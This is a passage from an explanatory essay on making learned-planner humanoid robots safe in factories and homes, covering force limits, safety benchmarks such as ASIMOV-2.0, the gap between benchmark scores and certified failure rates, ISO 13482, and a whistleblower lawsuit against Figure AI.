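A designer could give the robot a separate lifting mode with a higher force limit, a low pressure limit and a very low speed. These limits would need new data, since the existing ones rest largely on tests of healthy adults. The designer would also have to decide who or what can select the mode. If the planner could select it, the robot might press with 343 N on a person trapped against a wall because the planner had mistaken one situation for another. It would be safer to allow the mode only while a carer holds down a switch, but then the robot could not lift someone who lives alone unless a carer was there.

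### Narrowing the work

The cautious response is to confine the robot to tasks, tools and places that an engineer has assessed. A learned planner is still useful within those bounds because it can handle boxes that arrive crooked, stacked or half open, while the engineer knows that the boxes and their contents are always the same.

Physical restrictions, such as a locked aisle, a low payload limit or a gripper too wide to hold a knife, are the easiest to enforce because they don't depend on interpreting what the robot sees. A list of permitted objects brings a trained model back into the safety decision, because the robot has to recognise an object before it can refuse to pick it up.

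A robot's permissions also have to be specific to the site. *ARC* (2026), a proposed scheme for governing deployed robots, points out that testing a model's behaviour does not certify the complete system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The scheme adds separate layers for certifying the system and setting site permissions.

The drawback is that the buyer pays for a general-purpose robot but needs an engineer for each new job. This seems acceptable for a factory with a few dozen tasks, since factories already work this way. It's much less realistic for a household, where people want help with whatever comes up that day.

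### Adding judgement to the planner

The alternative is to teach the robot's model which actions are dangerous because of what they involve. Roboticists said in 2009 that they could not build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine because the laws are in English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) notes this and argues that large models can now apply rules in ordinary language. It introduced the first ASIMOV benchmark and ways to automatically amend a robot's written rules so that the robot's answers agree better with the benchmark's.

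Google DeepMind keeps physical safeguards and adds the model's judgement about safety. The model described in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reasons about safety before acting and triggers lower-level systems, such as collision avoidance, when needed.

Jindal and colleagues released the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, in September 2025. They started from US hospital reports of real injuries and a list of physical constraints on robots, and used generative models to turn these into written scenarios, images and short videos. Human raters supplied the correct answers. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the model must name the most likely injury and say whether telling the grandmother would reduce the risk. In another, the model is told that each of its arms can lift 10 kg and must point out the objects it can safely pick up.

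| Task | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury | 319 written scenarios | 92.3% correct on average for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Recognise whether the injury would be severe | Same scenarios | 88.7% correct on average for the same three |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | Same scenarios | 74% correct for the top models |
| Judge the severity of injury after the action | Same scenarios | 66% correct for the top models |
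| Find the last moment at which a robot could prevent the injury | 287 videos | Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second in 56% |
| Respect the robot's physical constraints | 164 images | Violations in 38.6% to 75%, depending on the model |

The models were better at naming a danger than at judging how an action would affect it, which is the skill a robot needs more. They also did worse with video than with text, which matters because a robot has to recognise risks from what it sees. GPT-5's accuracy in recognising risks was 40% lower with video. Smaller, faster models generally scored below the large ones, a problem for robots that may need a small model on board to react quickly. Giving the models more time to reason helped, as did training them on examples of reasoning about physical constraints.

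Newer models have replaced the ones in the table, and the benchmark has changed too. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced ASIMOV-Agentic on 30 July. It tests whether the reasoning model that directs a robot's planner refuses unsafe calls to the planner, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. These tests are closer to the decisions in the kitchen example than multiple-choice questions are. The announcement gives no scores.

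*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's new reasoning model outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model also halted a humanoid when a person was close and resumed work only once the area was clear. Parada calls this kind of stop a key requirement in collaborative safety standards. Those standards also require evidence of how reliably the stop works, and Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the ability of the company's models to stop for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

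### Why a benchmark score is not a PFH

To convert a benchmark score (a share of questions) into a PFH (dangerous failures per hour), an engineer would have to know how often the robot meets a dangerous situation. If it met one every hour and misjudged 7.7% of them, as the three models did on average when naming injuries, it would make a mistake about every 13 hours. PL d allows one dangerous failure in a million hours. The comparison is only illustrative, because many mistakes would do no harm and the number of dangerous situations varies between homes.

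The average score is also a poor guide to how a model would perform on an ordinary day in a particular kitchen, because of how the scenarios were selected. Jindal and colleagues rebalanced the hospital reports across types of injury, so the mix does not match how often those injuries happen. They discarded scenarios on which the raters disagreed, although ambiguous situations are common in a kitchen. Both choices make sense in a test for comparing models. Even a perfect score on all 319 scenarios would show only that the error rate on similar scenarios was below about 0.9%.

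A PFH also differs from many benchmarks in covering everything from the sensor to the motor, not only the model. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) criticises evaluations that pause the environment while the model computes. It also shows how much a result depends on the software around the model. On the same 42 robot tasks, different teams reported success rates of 22% to 85% for GPT-6 Astra.

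A correct decision can still cause an accident if the robot acts on it at the wrong time. Hansen and Xu report a mean error of 0.96 seconds in identifying when a critical event occurs in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. At 50 millilitres per second, a robot that stopped pouring that late would overfill the cup by 48 millilitres.

Developers can still use the scores to compare versions of a model and find weaknesses. In ASIMOV-2.0, for example, models made the most errors on constraints about the gripper's shape and type. For a harm like the toy on the stairs, a model that prevents three accidents out of four is much better than a safety controller that prevents none. The danger is that a manufacturer takes a high score as a reason to relax the speed and force limits, which protect people even when the model's judgement is wrong.

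### What changes in a home

In a factory, an integrator can inspect the floor, fence off the stairs and train the staff. Nobody does this for a household, so the manufacturer has to assess the risks in all its customers' homes in advance, without seeing them.

In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that supplies data for training AI, lists children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects among the difficulties. He thinks humanoid developers are about a decade behind makers of self-driving cars in building systems that learn from failures. His company would benefit from closing that gap, but his list of difficulties is hard to dispute.

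Rules that work for adults can also fail around children. A boundary that keeps the robot's arm below an adult's shoulders still allows it at the height of a toddler's face, where ISO/TS 15066 sets its lowest force limit. Prather and Keller warn that a falling humanoid could trap a toddler or a pet, and the average robot model in their database weighs 66 kg. A four-year-old can also give the robot instructions unless the manufacturer finds a reliable way to decide whom it should obey.

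Testing in public places has not gone as far as in factories. In an underpass at Ulm, Memmesheimer and colleagues tested whether a cleaning robot's safety functions worked but did not calculate how often they would fail. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that standards lag behind the technology.

The main international standard for robots in homes is ISO 13482, from 2014. It covers three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people. A humanoid that does housework would count as a mobile servant. The standard also covers harm to pets and property where appropriate. It excludes medical devices, which may rule out a robot that lifts hospital patients. ISO's robotics committee has drafted a revision that widens the scope to service robots in general, including commercial ones,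 but manufacturers would still have to foresee the tasks their customers will ask for.

The Norwegian-American company 1X, which began taking orders for its Neo home humanoid in October 2025, emphasises the robot's body as a safety measure. Neo weighs about 30 kg, has a soft covering and moves its joints with tendons. Prather and Keller count 1X as one of only two exceptions to humanoid makers' use of hard metal, carbon fibre or plastic. A light, soft body is a sound way to reduce harm from blows and falls because it works without sensors or software. A 30 kg robot releases half as much energy in a fall as a 60 kg robot of the same height.

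However, a soft hand can still spill boiling water. A manufacturer could forbid its robot to handle anything hot, heavy or sharp. That rule would cover the pan and the knife as long as the robot recognised them, but it would also rule out most cooking.

### The lawsuit against Figure

There is little public information about how companies make these decisions. One source is a lawsuit by Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he filed it on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

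Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports Gruendel's claim that when he arrived, Figure had no formal risk assessment for its robots and no system for reporting incidents. In early 2025, the chief executive, Brett Adcock, allegedly asked him what it would take to put the robots in homes. Gruendel wrote a plan, which he says Adcock ignored. He also says that company leaders weakened a safety plan after investors had seen and liked it.

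In July 2025, Gruendel ran impact tests in which, according to the suit, the robot moved at superhuman speed and hit with twenty times the force at which pain begins. He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. These figures imply that a skull fractures at less than ten times the pain threshold he used, so the result depends heavily on that threshold. The suit also says that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator next to an employee, leaving a gash about 6 millimetres deep in its steel door. Gruendel says the company began work on an emergency stop for the staff around the robots and then largely abandoned it.

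Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and that his claims are "falsehoods" it will discredit in court. When the reports appeared in November 2025, the case had just begun and no court had tested the evidence.

Speed and force limits do cover harms like the alleged blows. If the test results are accurate, a robot free to move at that speed near people needed an enforced speed limit or a fence well before anyone had to consider whether it could safely handle a kettle.
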